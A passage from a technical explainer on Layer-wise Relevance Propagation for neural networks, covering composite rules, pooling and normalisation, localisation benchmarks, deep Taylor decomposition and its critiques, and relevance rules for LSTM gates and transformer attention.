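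The composite uses LRP-γ or LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues argue that a stack of many convolutional layers is strongly nonlinear, so it is hard to tell whether an individual pixel raised or lowered the output. They consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, which these rules do by favouring positive contributions. Kohlbrenner and colleagues add that a convolutional unit typically detects a local feature and feeds into a ReLU, which lets only positive sums through. It therefore makes sense to distribute the unit's relevance according to what activated it.

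In the convolutional layers, the composite's z+ rule produces a cleaner map but loses some information about what counted against a feature. For example, the single unit h = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂) with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 outputs 1.5, which rises to 2 if x₂ is removed. LRP-0 correctly gives x₂ a score of −0.5, but the z+ rule gives it 0.

The lowest layer needs its own rule because its inputs are pixels instead of ReLU activations. LRP-γ and LRP-αβ are designed for inputs that are never negative, but image networks often receive pixel values with the average colour subtracted. If a pixel is negative and its weight is positive, LRP-γ enlarges a negative contribution, although it is meant to favour positive ones. A pixel of exactly average colour has the value zero, so any rule that distributes relevance in proportion to contributions gives it none, even if it lies in the middle of the object.

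The flat rule avoids both problems because it doesn't use the pixel values. In the first layer of VGG-16, each unit takes its input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, and the rule divides the unit's relevance equally among these 27 inputs. Little detail is lost because the patch is small. In a dense layer, where every unit has the same inputs, the flat rule would give all the inputs the same score, so Kohlbrenner and colleagues call it unsuitable there. The alternative at the input is a pixel rule such as zᴮ, which takes into account the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

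Applying the flat rule to more than the first layer also gives a coarser map. Kohlbrenner and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of a cat and a dog. Without the flat rule, the map for "tiger cat" highlights the fur pattern. With the flat rule in all convolutional and pooling layers, it marks only the cat's general area.

The settings within a composite vary widely. *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the guide to the PyTorch LRP library Zennit, builds a composite that uses the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε in the dense layers, with ε = 0.000001. With ε that small, LRP-ε is practically the same as LRP-0. Montavon, by contrast, set ε to a quarter of the typical sum in the middle layers of VGG-16.

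### Pooling and batch normalisation

Image networks also contain pooling layers, which shrink the image by replacing each small block of activations with a single number. Max pooling keeps the largest activation in the block, and LRP gives that activation all the relevance. The ordinary gradient of max pooling does the same, so Zennit leaves that gradient unchanged. This rule can exaggerate the importance of the largest activation. If a block contains 4, 3.9, 1 and 0, the 4 gets all the relevance, although removing it would lower the output only to 3.9.

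Average pooling is a linear layer whose weights are all positive and equal. LRP divides the relevance in proportion to the activations, so the inputs in the same block receive 45%, 44%, 11% and 0%. LRP-0, LRP-γ and the z+ rule give the same result here because there are no negative contributions. For the same reason, LRP-αβ with α = 2 would double the relevance at every average-pooling layer.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's sum z. During training, the rescaling depends on the other images in the batch, but afterwards it uses fixed numbers:

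BN(z) = g(z − m)/s + c,

where m and s are the stored mean and spread of the sum, and g and c are learned. If z = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + b comes from a convolutional or dense layer, one can absorb the rescaling into that layer by replacing each weight wᵢ with gwᵢ/s and the bias b with g(b − m)/s + c. The new layer computes exactly the same function as the old pair. Samek and colleagues make this change after training and before applying LRP, so that LRP never meets a separate normalisation layer. Where a ReLU stands between the two, the rescaling has to go into the next layer instead.

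The change matters because LRP depends on more than the function that a network computes, as Zennit's guide points out. For example, with inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, a first linear layer could compute p = x₁ − x₂ = 2 and q = x₂ = 1, and a second could add them to give 3. The z+ rule gives p a relevance of 2, which goes entirely to x₁, and q a relevance of 1, which goes to x₂. But p + q equals x₁, so if the two layers are merged into one, the z+ rule gives x₁ all 3 and x₂ nothing. LRP-0 gives 3 and 0 either way. So for the rules that favour positive contributions, two networks with identical outputs can have different explanations. Merging layers removes one arbitrary difference, but leaves open how to handle biases.

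### A test with bounding boxes

By 2019 many researchers were using composites, but according to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, they had justified this only by looking at the heatmaps. Kohlbrenner's team ran what it describes as the first quantitative test, measuring how much of the relevance fell inside boxes that people had drawn around the objects in two sets of photographs.

They explained VGG-16's outputs for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, where each image has one labelled class. They also explained the outputs of CaffeNet, a shallower network, for about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007, which often show objects of several classes. For these images they computed a separate map for each class present, about 15,000 in total. On both datasets they explained the correct class, whatever the network had predicted.

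Their basic measure μ is the positive relevance inside the box divided by all the positive relevance in the image. A large box makes a high μ easy, so they also multiply it by the area of the image divided by the area of the box:

μ_w = μ · (image area / box area).

If a box fills a quarter of the image and holds half of the positive relevance, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2. A map that spreads relevance evenly over the image always has a μ_w of 1.

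Each composite uses LRP-0, or a nearly equivalent LRP-ε, in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive values back through each ReLU.

| Method | Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at input | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.475 | 1.797 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 1.704 |
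| Composite, α = 1, flat rule at input | 2.598 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| LRP-αβ everywhere, α = 2 | 1.843 | 1.702 |
| z+ rule everywhere | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 1.640 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The best composite ranked first on both datasets, and on Pascal VOC every composite beat every single rule by a wide margin. Among the single rules, LRP-0 did better than LRP-αβ on Pascal VOC and worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor result on ImageNet to shattered gradients caused by the depth of VGG-16, which has 21 layers by their count against 13 for CaffeNet. They attribute the poor result of LRP-αβ on Pascal VOC to the fact that it tends to highlight every object in the picture, which does little harm on ImageNet because only one class is labelled in each image.

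On ImageNet, the evidence for composites is weaker than it appears from the top row. The composites with α = 1 scored 1.704, almost the same as LRP-αβ with α = 2 in every layer. Without the correction for size, the best composite put 71.4% of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 71.0% for Guided Backprop and 54.7% for an even spread. The advantage comes from small objects. When the box filled no more than a quarter of the image, the figures were 39.7%, 31.2% and 12.8%. The flat rule improved the composite with α = 2 on both sets, but with α = 1 it made no difference on ImageNet and slightly lowered the score on Pascal VOC.

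The test assumes that the networks recognise an object from the object itself. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a correct explanation would put relevance on the water and get a low score. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked the assumption by covering either the box around the object or everything outside it with the average colour and running the network again. Covering the object lowered the logit of the correct class more than covering the background did, especially for small objects. The results for small objects are more convincing because covering them hides only a small part of the picture.

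The check supports the assumption on average, but not for every image or class. It also doesn't show that a map inside the box reflects what the network did there. Guided Backprop outscored LRP-0 on ImageNet, yet in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' example its maps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" highlighted the same areas. A method that found conspicuous objects without using the network could score well on images with a single labelled class, so the Pascal VOC results are the stronger evidence for composites. The measure counts only positive relevance, so it doesn't test whether the negative scores are right.

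### Where other choices work better

The usual composite was developed for networks that classify photographs, and Samek and colleagues list cases where a simpler rule did better. LRP-ε worked well on a convolutional network that classifies text. The z+ rule, which tends to be too unselective for photographs, worked very well for deciding which parts of a network to prune. The z+ rule also beat a composite of LRP-αβ and LRP-ε in quantitative tests on a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric objects.

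For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest first trying the z+ rule in every hidden layer, since it has no settings to choose. On Kohlbrenner and colleagues' measure, this default was the worst of the LRP variants on Pascal VOC and the second worst on ImageNet. It is a reasonable first check of whether an explanation is possible, but it is poor at telling two classes apart.

One can search automatically for the best rules and settings if there is an objective measure of quality for the task, but choosing that measure is difficult. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde and colleagues (2023) evaluate settings by their faithfulness to the network, complexity, robustness, localisation and response to randomised logits. They note that the available metrics partly contradict one another, so the best setting depends on which of these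 properties matter to the user.

### How large γ should be

Recommended values of γ can differ by a factor of thousands. The software described in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* defaults to 0.25. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026) use 100 and 1,000 in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, and argue that a small γ can make the scores unstable.

If a unit's positive contributions sum to P and its negative contributions sum to −N, the denominator in LRP-γ, without the bias, is (1 + γ)P − N, which can be close to zero. With P = 1, N = 2 and γ = 0.9, it is −0.1, so the positive contributions together receive −19 times the unit's relevance and the negative ones 20 times. With the same P and N but γ = 100, the denominator is 99 and the multiples are 1.02 and −0.02.

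This can't happen to a ReLU unit if the denominator includes the bias. Such a unit has relevance only if its sum is positive, and enlarging the positive weights can only increase that sum. It can happen when a program leaves out the bias, or when a network uses a smooth activation function such as GELU, as many newer image networks do, because GELU gives a unit with a negative sum a small activation instead of zero. For the ReLU networks that LRP-γ was designed for, a small γ is therefore less risky than you would expect from the general formula.

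Binder and colleagues give a condition that rules out small denominators. γ must be greater than 1 and large enough that

N < √γ · P

for every unit with at least some positive contributions. With γ = 100, the negative contributions may be up to ten times as large as the positive ones, and with γ = 1,000 about 32 times. If the condition holds for γ = 100, the positive contributions to a unit receive at most 1.11 times its relevance and the negative ones at most −0.11 times.

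These limits matter because they multiply from layer to layer. A unit that passes on 1.11 and −0.11 times its relevance increases the total size of the scores, ignoring signs, by a factor of 1.22, or about 24 over 16 layers. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 can triple the total in each layer, which gives a factor of up to 43 million over 16 layers. Under the z+ rule the total never grows. Binder and colleagues prove looser limits of the same kind, and their main point is that the limits for LRP-αβ don't depend on the weights. A comparable limit for the gradient depends on the size of the weights in every layer, so it can be very large in a network with large weights.

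They use the limits to work out how many maps to average. Users sometimes average the maps of many slightly altered copies of an image, such as copies with added noise or shifted colours, to get a steadier result. The narrower the range of possible scores, the fewer copies are needed. For the z+ rule with a starting value of 1, about 185 copies guarantee with 95% probability that a given pixel's average score is within 0.1 of its true mean. This guarantee is too weak to be of much use, because a typical score among the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image is far below 0.1.

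Binder and colleagues compared LRP with the gradient on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks: ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and Swin-V2-Tiny, which uses attention as well as convolution. For each image and method, they made maps for two separate sets of altered copies, averaged the maps within each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. They then divided the median distance for the gradient by the median distance for LRP, so a ratio above 1 means that LRP was steadier.

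Without any correction for scale, the z+ rule was 463 times as steady as the gradient on ResNet-50, with added noise and 100 copies. Most of this difference arises because gradients are larger numbers. Scaling each average map to the same overall length reduced the ratio to 1.2. For LRP-αβ with α = 2, the ratio after scaling was 0.5, so the gradient was steadier than that rule.

On the scaled maps, LRP-γ with a fixed γ of 100 did worse than the gradient on all three networks. Binder and colleagues therefore also tested a version that tunes γ automatically, which they call lifted γ. The name suggests that the method raises γ wherever the chosen value is too low for the condition to hold. The ratios for scaled maps, again with added noise and 100 copies, were:

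| Network | z+ rule | LRP-γ, γ = 100 | LRP-γ, γ = 100, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 1.8 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

Tuning made LRP-γ steadier on every network, though on EfficientNet-V2-S it was still less steady than the gradient. A steady map can still be wrong, since a map that ignored the image would be perfectly steady. But Binder and colleagues also found that too low a γ made the maps less faithful to the network, judging by how fast the class score fell when they removed the highest-scoring parts of the image first. In their example of a tricycle image on Swin-V2-Tiny, a γ of 10 was too low and 1,000 was appropriate. Neither value would be a sensible default for every network, so γ should be tuned for each one.

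For ResNet-50, the tuned γ was probably so large that LRP-γ had almost become the z+ rule. Before scaling, tuned LRP-γ was 463.0 times as steady as the gradient and the z+ rule was 462.7 times as steady, and their figures for 25 and 50 copies are also close. If so, LRP-γ would also share the z+ rule's weakness at telling classes apart, unless LRP-0 or LRP-ε is used for the layers near the output.

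## Deriving the rules from Taylor expansions

Many rules satisfy Bach and colleagues' constraints, and at first researchers chose among them mainly by looking at the heatmaps. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues tried to justify the choice mathematically by deriving a rule for each unit from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slope at a chosen point.

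The simplest version expands the whole network at once:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ + higher-order terms,

with the derivatives taken at x̃, the root point. If f(x̃) = 0 and the higher-order terms are small, the terms of the sum add up to the output, and each can serve as the relevance of one input. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred, because the trees and sky are then the same in both images and get no relevance.

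Other choices of x̃ reproduce older methods. If x̃ is a tiny step from the photograph in the direction that lowers the score fastest, the terms are proportional to the squared derivatives. This gives a sensitivity map, but almost all of the output remains unexplained in f(x̃). An all-zero x̃ gives gradient × input. The useful root points lie between these two, but searching for one among possible images is slow and can fail. The search can also end at an image that looks the same as the original to a person but gets a very different score, in which case the difference between the images doesn't explain the output.

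### Expanding one unit at a time

Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding each unit separately. It assumes that the relevance of unit k is its activation times a constant, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. This is true of the output unit, where cₖ = 1. As a function of the activations in the layer below, the relevance is then

Rₖ(a) = cₖ · max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ).

This is a single ReLU unit multiplied by cₖ. Wherever the unit is active, the function is a straight slope, so there are no higher-order terms and its derivative with respect to aⱼ is wⱼₖcₖ. Expanding it around a root point ã gives unit j the share

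(aⱼ − ãⱼ) · wⱼₖcₖ.

If the unit's sum is exactly zero at ã, the shares add up to Rₖ. Many points meet this condition, so Montavon and colleagues start from the actual activations and move in some direction v until the sum reaches zero. In symbols, ã = a − t·v, and the sum reaches zero when t = aₖ / Σₗ vₗwₗₖ. Putting this into the formula for the share gives

vⱼwⱼₖ / (Σₗ vₗwₗₖ) · Rₖ.

The constant has cancelled, so a program never has to compute it, or the root point. Each direction v gives a different propagation rule.

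The same step can be repeated one layer down only if Rⱼ is again an activation times a constant. Under LRP-0, Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, and the derivative gⱼ is constant as long as the same units stay active. Under other rules, the factor multiplying aⱼ varies with the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that this variation is slight because the factor depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any one activation. In the two-input example network, LRP-γ with γ = 1 at the output gives h₁ a relevance of 1.82 times its activation when x = (1, 2), and 2 times when x = (0.5, 2).

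Montavon and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't assume a constant. They trained a small extra model to predict the relevance of units from the activations below, then applied the Taylor expansion to that model. On a network for handwritten digits, the heatmaps were about as good as those based on the constant. This supports assuming a constant, but the network had only two layers of nonlinearity.

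### Rules for hidden layers

For LRP-ε, the root point is a scaled-down copy of the actual activations, ã = δ·a, with δ = ε/(aₖ + ε). The difference aⱼ − ãⱼ is then aⱼ · aₖ/(aₖ + ε). In a unit without a bias, j gets the share

aⱼ · aₖ/(aₖ + ε) · wⱼₖcₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ/(aₖ + ε) · Rₖ,

which is LRP-ε. This point is not quite a root, since the unit still has an activation of δaₖ there. That remainder is what the stabiliser absorbs. As ε approaches zero, so does δ, and the root point moves to the origin, where every activation in the layer is zero. The result is LRP-0.

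Samek and colleagues use the choice of root point to explain why LRP-0 is noisy in deep networks. LRP-0 uses the origin, which is far from the actual activations, so comparing the two brings in factors that have little to do with the prediction. LRP-ε uses a root point closer to the activations.

The derivation also explains two of the treatments of the bias. Expanding around the origin gives the bias its own share of the relevance, bₖcₖ. If we instead move towards the origin (v = a) and expand at the point where the sum reaches zero, the inputs share all the relevance in proportion to their contributions. This second version needs a bias of zero or less. With a positive bias, the unit is still active at the origin, and the sum reaches zero only at negative activations, which a ReLU layer cannot produce.

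LRP-γ uses the same line but moves inputs with positive weights faster, with vⱼ = (1 + γ)aⱼ if wⱼₖ is positive and vⱼ = aⱼ otherwise. The product vⱼwⱼₖ is then aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺), the numerator of LRP-γ. As γ grows, the other inputs hardly move before the unit's output reaches zero, so the limit is the z+ rule.

### Rules for the input layer

Montavon and colleagues derived two new rules for the first layer. The w² rule is for inputs that can take any value. It uses the root point closest to the actual input, which lies in the direction of the weights themselves, so v = w. The share of input i is

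wᵢₖ² / (Σₗ wₗₖ²) · Rₖ.

The input values don't appear in this formula and affect the result only through Rₖ. So if two images give a first-layer unit the same relevance, the formula divides that relevance among the inputs in the same way.

The zᴮ rule is for pixels, which have a lowest value l ≤ 0 and a highest value h ≥ 0. It moves the input towards the image that would suppress the unit most, with every pixel at l if its weight is positive and at h if its weight is negative. If the bias is not positive, the unit must be off at that extreme image, so the path contains a root point and never leaves the range of valid pixels. The resulting share is

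(xᵢwᵢₖ − lᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − hᵢwᵢₖ⁻) / (Σₗ xₗwₗₖ − lₗwₗₖ⁺ − hₗwₗₖ⁻) · Rₖ,

where wᵢₖ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. No numerator can be negative, because xᵢ is never below lᵢ or above hᵢ. A pixel with the value zero can receive relevance, unlike under LRP-0.

### One unit, four answers

The unit h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) from the example network shows how much the root point matters. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, its activation is 1. Suppose its relevance is also 1, so the constant is 1.

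| Rule | Root point | Distance from (1, 2) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.33, 1.33) | 0.94 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| w² rule | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| zᴮ rule, bounds 0 and 2 | (0.5, 2) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

One can check any row by hand. For LRP-γ, x₁ and x₂ are both 0.67 above their values at the root point. Multiplying this difference by their weights, 2 and −0.5, gives 1.33 and −0.33.

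All four root points switch the unit off, and all four pairs of scores add up to 1, but the score for x₂ is negative in two rows, positive in another and zero in the last. LRP-0 compares the actual x₂ of 2 with 0, and a rise from 0 to 2 lowers the unit's sum by 1. The w² rule compares it with 2.12, and the slightly lower actual value raises the sum by 0.06. The zᴮ rule's root point has the same x₂ as the input, because x₂ is already at its highest value. Each score is correct for its own root point, so a score for x₂ has no definite meaning unless the root point is known.

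The zᴮ rule's result also depends on the pixel bounds. For the same unit and input, raising the upper bound from 2 to 3 moves the root point to (0.6, 2.4) and gives x₁ a relevance of 0.8 and x₂ a relevance of 0.2.

Montavon and colleagues preferred rules whose scores are never negative. They call a heatmap consistent if it obeys conservation and has no negative scores, and they proved that the w², z+ and zᴮ rules produce consistent heatmaps for a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases. Ruling out negative scores means assuming that nothing in the image counts against the object. They acknowledge that even a map that gives the whole output to the first pixel is consistent.

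### How the derived rules performed

Their first experiment used images of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained a network with 400 hidden units to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Both input rules put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but their maps were blurred. The zᴮ maps lined up well with the digit and covered all of it, while the w² maps did not quite line up. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root point lost a large fraction of the relevance.

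They then explained the outputs of two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and the deeper GoogleNet, using the zᴮ rule for the first layer and the z+ rule for the others. These networks have positive biases, but the derivation assumes there are none, so they treated each positive bias as an extra unit that could receive relevance. The relevance maps covered whole objects and looked similar for both networks.

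Montavon and colleagues found advantages to both the derived rules and the original LRP rules. The derived rules gave similar maps across networks without tuning, while LRP-αβ with α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet but gave maps that were too sparse on GoogleNet. But the LRP maps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, and they left the reason for this to future work. Apart from checking the totals and signs, they judged the maps by eye.

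### The case against the derivation

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that the maps from several LRP and deep Taylor rules barely depended on the later layers of the network. A sound derivation ought to have ruled this out, so Sixt and Landgraf examined the theory in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022).

Their first objection is about how far away a root point may be. A ReLU network consists of many linear regions, sets of inputs that share the same gradient. A first-order expansion is exact inside one region, but across a boundary the error can be arbitrarily large. Expanding layer by layer, as deep Taylor decomposition does, doesn't allow root points any further away. A single ReLU unit has just one boundary, but the "constant" cₖ comes from the layers above and can also change when the activations move to the root point. Sixt and Landgraf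 proved that a valid root point must stay within the region in which the rest of the network, from that layer up to the output, is linear. These regions may be tiny, because their number can grow exponentially with depth.

They tested this on an untrained network with random weights, no positive biases, ten inputs and three layers of ten units each. They computed the root points explicitly for 1,000 random inputs. If a root point is in the right region, the gradient there must equal the gradient at the input. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, the gradients matched in only 38.7% of cases, and none of the four rules they tested reached 100%. The true failure rate may be higher, because two separate regions can have equal gradients. In 13.85% of cases, the LRP-γ root point gave the same network output as the input, so it could not explain that output.

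An untrained toy network is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee valid root points, but not how large the resulting errors are in a trained image network. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions, but they did not measure this.

The second objection applies even if every root point is valid. Suppose first that the root point stays put when the activations change slightly. The relevance of unit j is then (aⱼ − ãⱼ)gⱼ plus a constant, and its slope is simply gⱼ, the network's own gradient. The next layer down inherits that gradient, and so on to the input. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the result is

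R(x) = R(x̃) + (x − x̃) · gradient,

multiplied input by input. With a root point of zero, this is gradient × input again. A fixed root point for each region would be a natural choice, and cheap to compute, but it leads straight back to the method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on.

If the root point moves when the activations do, its movement changes the slope of the relevance and therefore what the next layer receives. For example, if ãⱼ always equals half of aⱼ, the slope is half as large. The theory sets no limit on this movement, so one can choose it to produce any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf therefore call the theory "clearly insufficient."

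This freedom exists even for a single unit. For h₂, the root point (1 − r₁/2, 2 + 2r₂) produces any chosen scores r₁ and r₂ that add up to 1. The point (0.75, 3) gives an equal split, and (3.5, 14) gives the absurd scores of −5 and 6. Both points switch the unit off, and both contain only positive values, so they could be the activations of a ReLU layer.

One could rule out such choices by always taking the nearest root point within the allowed range. Montavon and colleagues wanted root points near the input, but they found the nearest one hard to compute when the range is limited. For the z+ and zᴮ rules, they searched only along one convenient line. That line leads to the nearest valid point for h₂ with bounds 0 and 2, but it doesn't always do so.

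Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function would remove the boundaries between regions. But Sixt and Landgraf showed that each expansion then raises the order of the derivatives by one. A network with n layers therefore needs nth-order derivatives, and nobody knows how such long chains of derivatives behave.

They also tested the z+ rule on questions about pictures of geometric objects, where its maps had highlighted the right objects in earlier tests. They trained their own network, which reached 93.5% accuracy, and compared 1,000 maps. Changing the question changed the map, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one made no visible difference. They attribute the first result to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features before the later layers. Despite its derivation and proof of consistency, the z+ rule could therefore find the object a question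 asked about without showing why the network answered "sphere" rather than "cube".

### What the derivation can still do

Samek and colleagues made the main defence of the theory before the critique appeared. They argue that the rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined" once one knows their root points, and that each local expansion is so simple that shattered gradients do not arise. The theory also helps match rules to layers. LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ all have root points without negative values, which suits layers that receive ReLU activations, while the zᴮ rule suits pixels.

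Sixt and Landgraf note that root points for LRP-γ can have negative values, which lie outside the range of ReLU activations, but this can happen only when the bias is positive. For example, with a bias of 1, h₂ has an activation of 2, and the search line for γ = 1 reaches zero at (−0.33, 0.67). The two sides therefore disagree mainly because they have different networks in mind.

The expansion is exact for the simplified function, a ReLU unit times a constant, which could answer the objection about regions. The derivation then depends on whether that factor can be treated as constant. For LRP-0 it is constant within a region, and the result is gradient × input. For the rules that were supposed to do better in the hidden layers, it is only roughly constant, and the argument about nested sums gives no bound on the error.

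*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) questions the practice of judging explanations by randomising a network's layers. The proofs about root points do not depend on such tests.

The rules therefore follow from the Taylor expansion only once a root point and a constant cₖ are given. The w² and zᴮ rules were derived this way, but the theory doesn't determine which root point to use, and LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ came before it. Sixt and Landgraf also point out that no set of axioms singles out deep Taylor decomposition. By contrast, Shapley values, which divide a total among the players of a cooperative game, are the only division that satisfies four stated axioms.

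Later practice is consistent with this reading. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) still lists the root point and the treatment of the bias as design choices, and Higgs and colleagues write that the choice of rule for each layer "should be justified". *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes how researchers have extended the approach to attention layers, where the same choices arise.

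For image networks, the justification for the rules has come from experiments. The best composite in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' bounding-box test used LRP-αβ with α = 2 and the flat rule, neither of which is covered by deep Taylor decomposition, according to Samek and colleagues.

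## Rules for attention, normalisation and gates

The rules so far apply to units that multiply each input by a fixed weight and add the results. Language models and many newer image models also multiply activations by each other and divide them by quantities computed from the same input. Neither operation produces a sum with one term for each input, so there are no separate contributions to use for distributing relevance.

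In a product such as 2 × 3, either factor could count as the weight. Gradient × input therefore gives each factor the full output as its relevance, which is why the total was twice the output in the earlier example of f(x, y) = xy. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) proved in *AttnLRP* that LRP-ε doubles the relevance in the same way when two matrices of activations are multiplied.

Rescaling causes the opposite error. A common form of normalisation divides each activation by the root mean square of all the activations in its group. For activations of 7 and 1, the root mean square is 5 and the outputs are 1.4 and 0.2. The derivatives of the first output are 0.004 and −0.028, so gradient × input gives scores of 0.028 and −0.028, which add up to zero instead of 1.4. The scores add up to zero for any function whose output stays the same when all its inputs are multiplied by the same factor,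 because their sum measures the effect of that scaling.

In practice, the denominator includes a small constant ε, which prevents a tiny part of the relevance from being lost. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed that a normalisation layer of this kind loses a fraction Var/(Var + ε) of its relevance, where Var is the variance of the activations. With a variance of 1 and the usual ε of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance is left.

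### Gates in recurrent networks

Researchers first had to deal with products in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory along. In the most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), gates control what enters and leaves the memory. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal:

p = tanh(zₛ) · sigmoid(z_g).

Both zₛ and z_g are weighted sums, so LRP-ε can pass their relevance back once it is known. The remaining step is to divide the relevance of p between the signal and the gate.

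Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared four ways to divide relevance between a signal and the gate that multiplies it. The first gives all of it to the signal, and the second gives half to each. The proportional rule gives the signal a share of zₛ/(zₛ + z_g), and the absolute rule uses the absolute values of zₛ and z_g in the same formula. For zₛ = 2, z_g = −1.9 and a relevance of 1, the signal receives 1, 0.5, 20 and about 0.51 under the four rules, respectively, and the gate receives the remainder.

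| Rule | Signal | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 1 | 0 |
| Proportional | 20 | −19 |
| Absolute | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proportional rule borrows the formula for sums, but the network never adds zₛ and z_g, so their sum has no meaning here.

Arras and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to justify giving the gate no relevance. They model the relevance of p as the product above times a constant. The sigmoid is never zero, so the product is zero only where zₛ = 0, and every root point must lie there. At such a point, the slope with respect to z_g contains the factor tanh(0), so the slope and the gate's share are both zero. The signal's share is only approximate because tanh levels off. At zₛ = 2, the first-order term is about twice the true value. It would be exact if the network used a ReLU or no function in place of tanh.

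They tested the rules on an LSTM that rates the sentiment of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) on a five-point scale. For each of 1,849 test sentences, they computed the relevance of every word for the correct class and removed up to five words. They removed the most relevant words first if the network had classified the sentence correctly, which should lower accuracy, and the least relevant first if it had not, which should raise accuracy.

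When the signal took all the relevance, LRP did about as well on the correctly classified sentences as measuring the effect of removing each word separately. Gradient × input did somewhat worse. On both groups of sentences, the other three LRP rules were hardly better than removing words at random.

In the second test, which had a known answer, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs, with 17 parameters each, to add two marked numbers in a sequence. Each number's relevance should rise and fall with its value, and under the signal-takes-all rule the correlation between relevance and value was almost 1.

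A drawback of the rule is that inputs get no credit for opening or closing a gate. If the word "not" affects the memory only by closing a gate, it receives no relevance through the memory.

Gates also determine how far back relevance reaches. At each step, an LSTM multiplies its old memory by a forget gate before adding anything new. If that gate is always 0.9, a word read 20 steps ago keeps 12% of its original effect on the memory, and LRP reduces its relevance by the same factor. Arras and colleagues therefore proposed simplified LSTMs for users who care about explanations. In one, the forget gate is fixed at 1 and the other gates receive no direct input from the data, so all the relevance reaches the data through the signal.

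### What attention computes

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, represents each token (a word, part of a word or patch of an image) by a list of numbers called a vector. Its attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens j and i is the product of j's query and i's key, divided by a constant:

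Zⱼᵢ = Σᵣ QⱼᵣKᵢᵣ / √d,

where d is the length of the query. The softmax function turns the scores in row j into positive attention weights that add up to 1:

Aⱼᵢ = exp(Zⱼᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Zⱼₖ).

The output for token j is the average of the values, using these weights:

Oⱼₚ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ,

where p runs over the entries of the vector.

Attention contains two products of activations, QK and AV, with a softmax in between. Suppose a token attends to two other tokens with scores of 1.10 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are the single numbers 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

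### Holding the weights constant

Ali and colleagues blame attention and normalisation for most of the unreliability of gradient-based explanations in transformers. The remedy in *XAI for Transformers* is to "detach" part of the computation, which means treating some intermediate results as constants during the backward pass. For attention, the constants are the weights A. The output is then a linear function of the values, and LRP-0 applies:

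R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ).

If the output in the example has a relevance of 5, the two values get 3 and 2, and the queries and keys get nothing. This method, conservative propagation, treats attention the way the signal-takes-all rule treats a gate, and it has the same limitation. It explains what information arrived from each token, but not why the network gave that token a large weight.

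### Splitting the relevance equally

Achtibat and colleagues object that this leaves part of the model unexplained. AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ),

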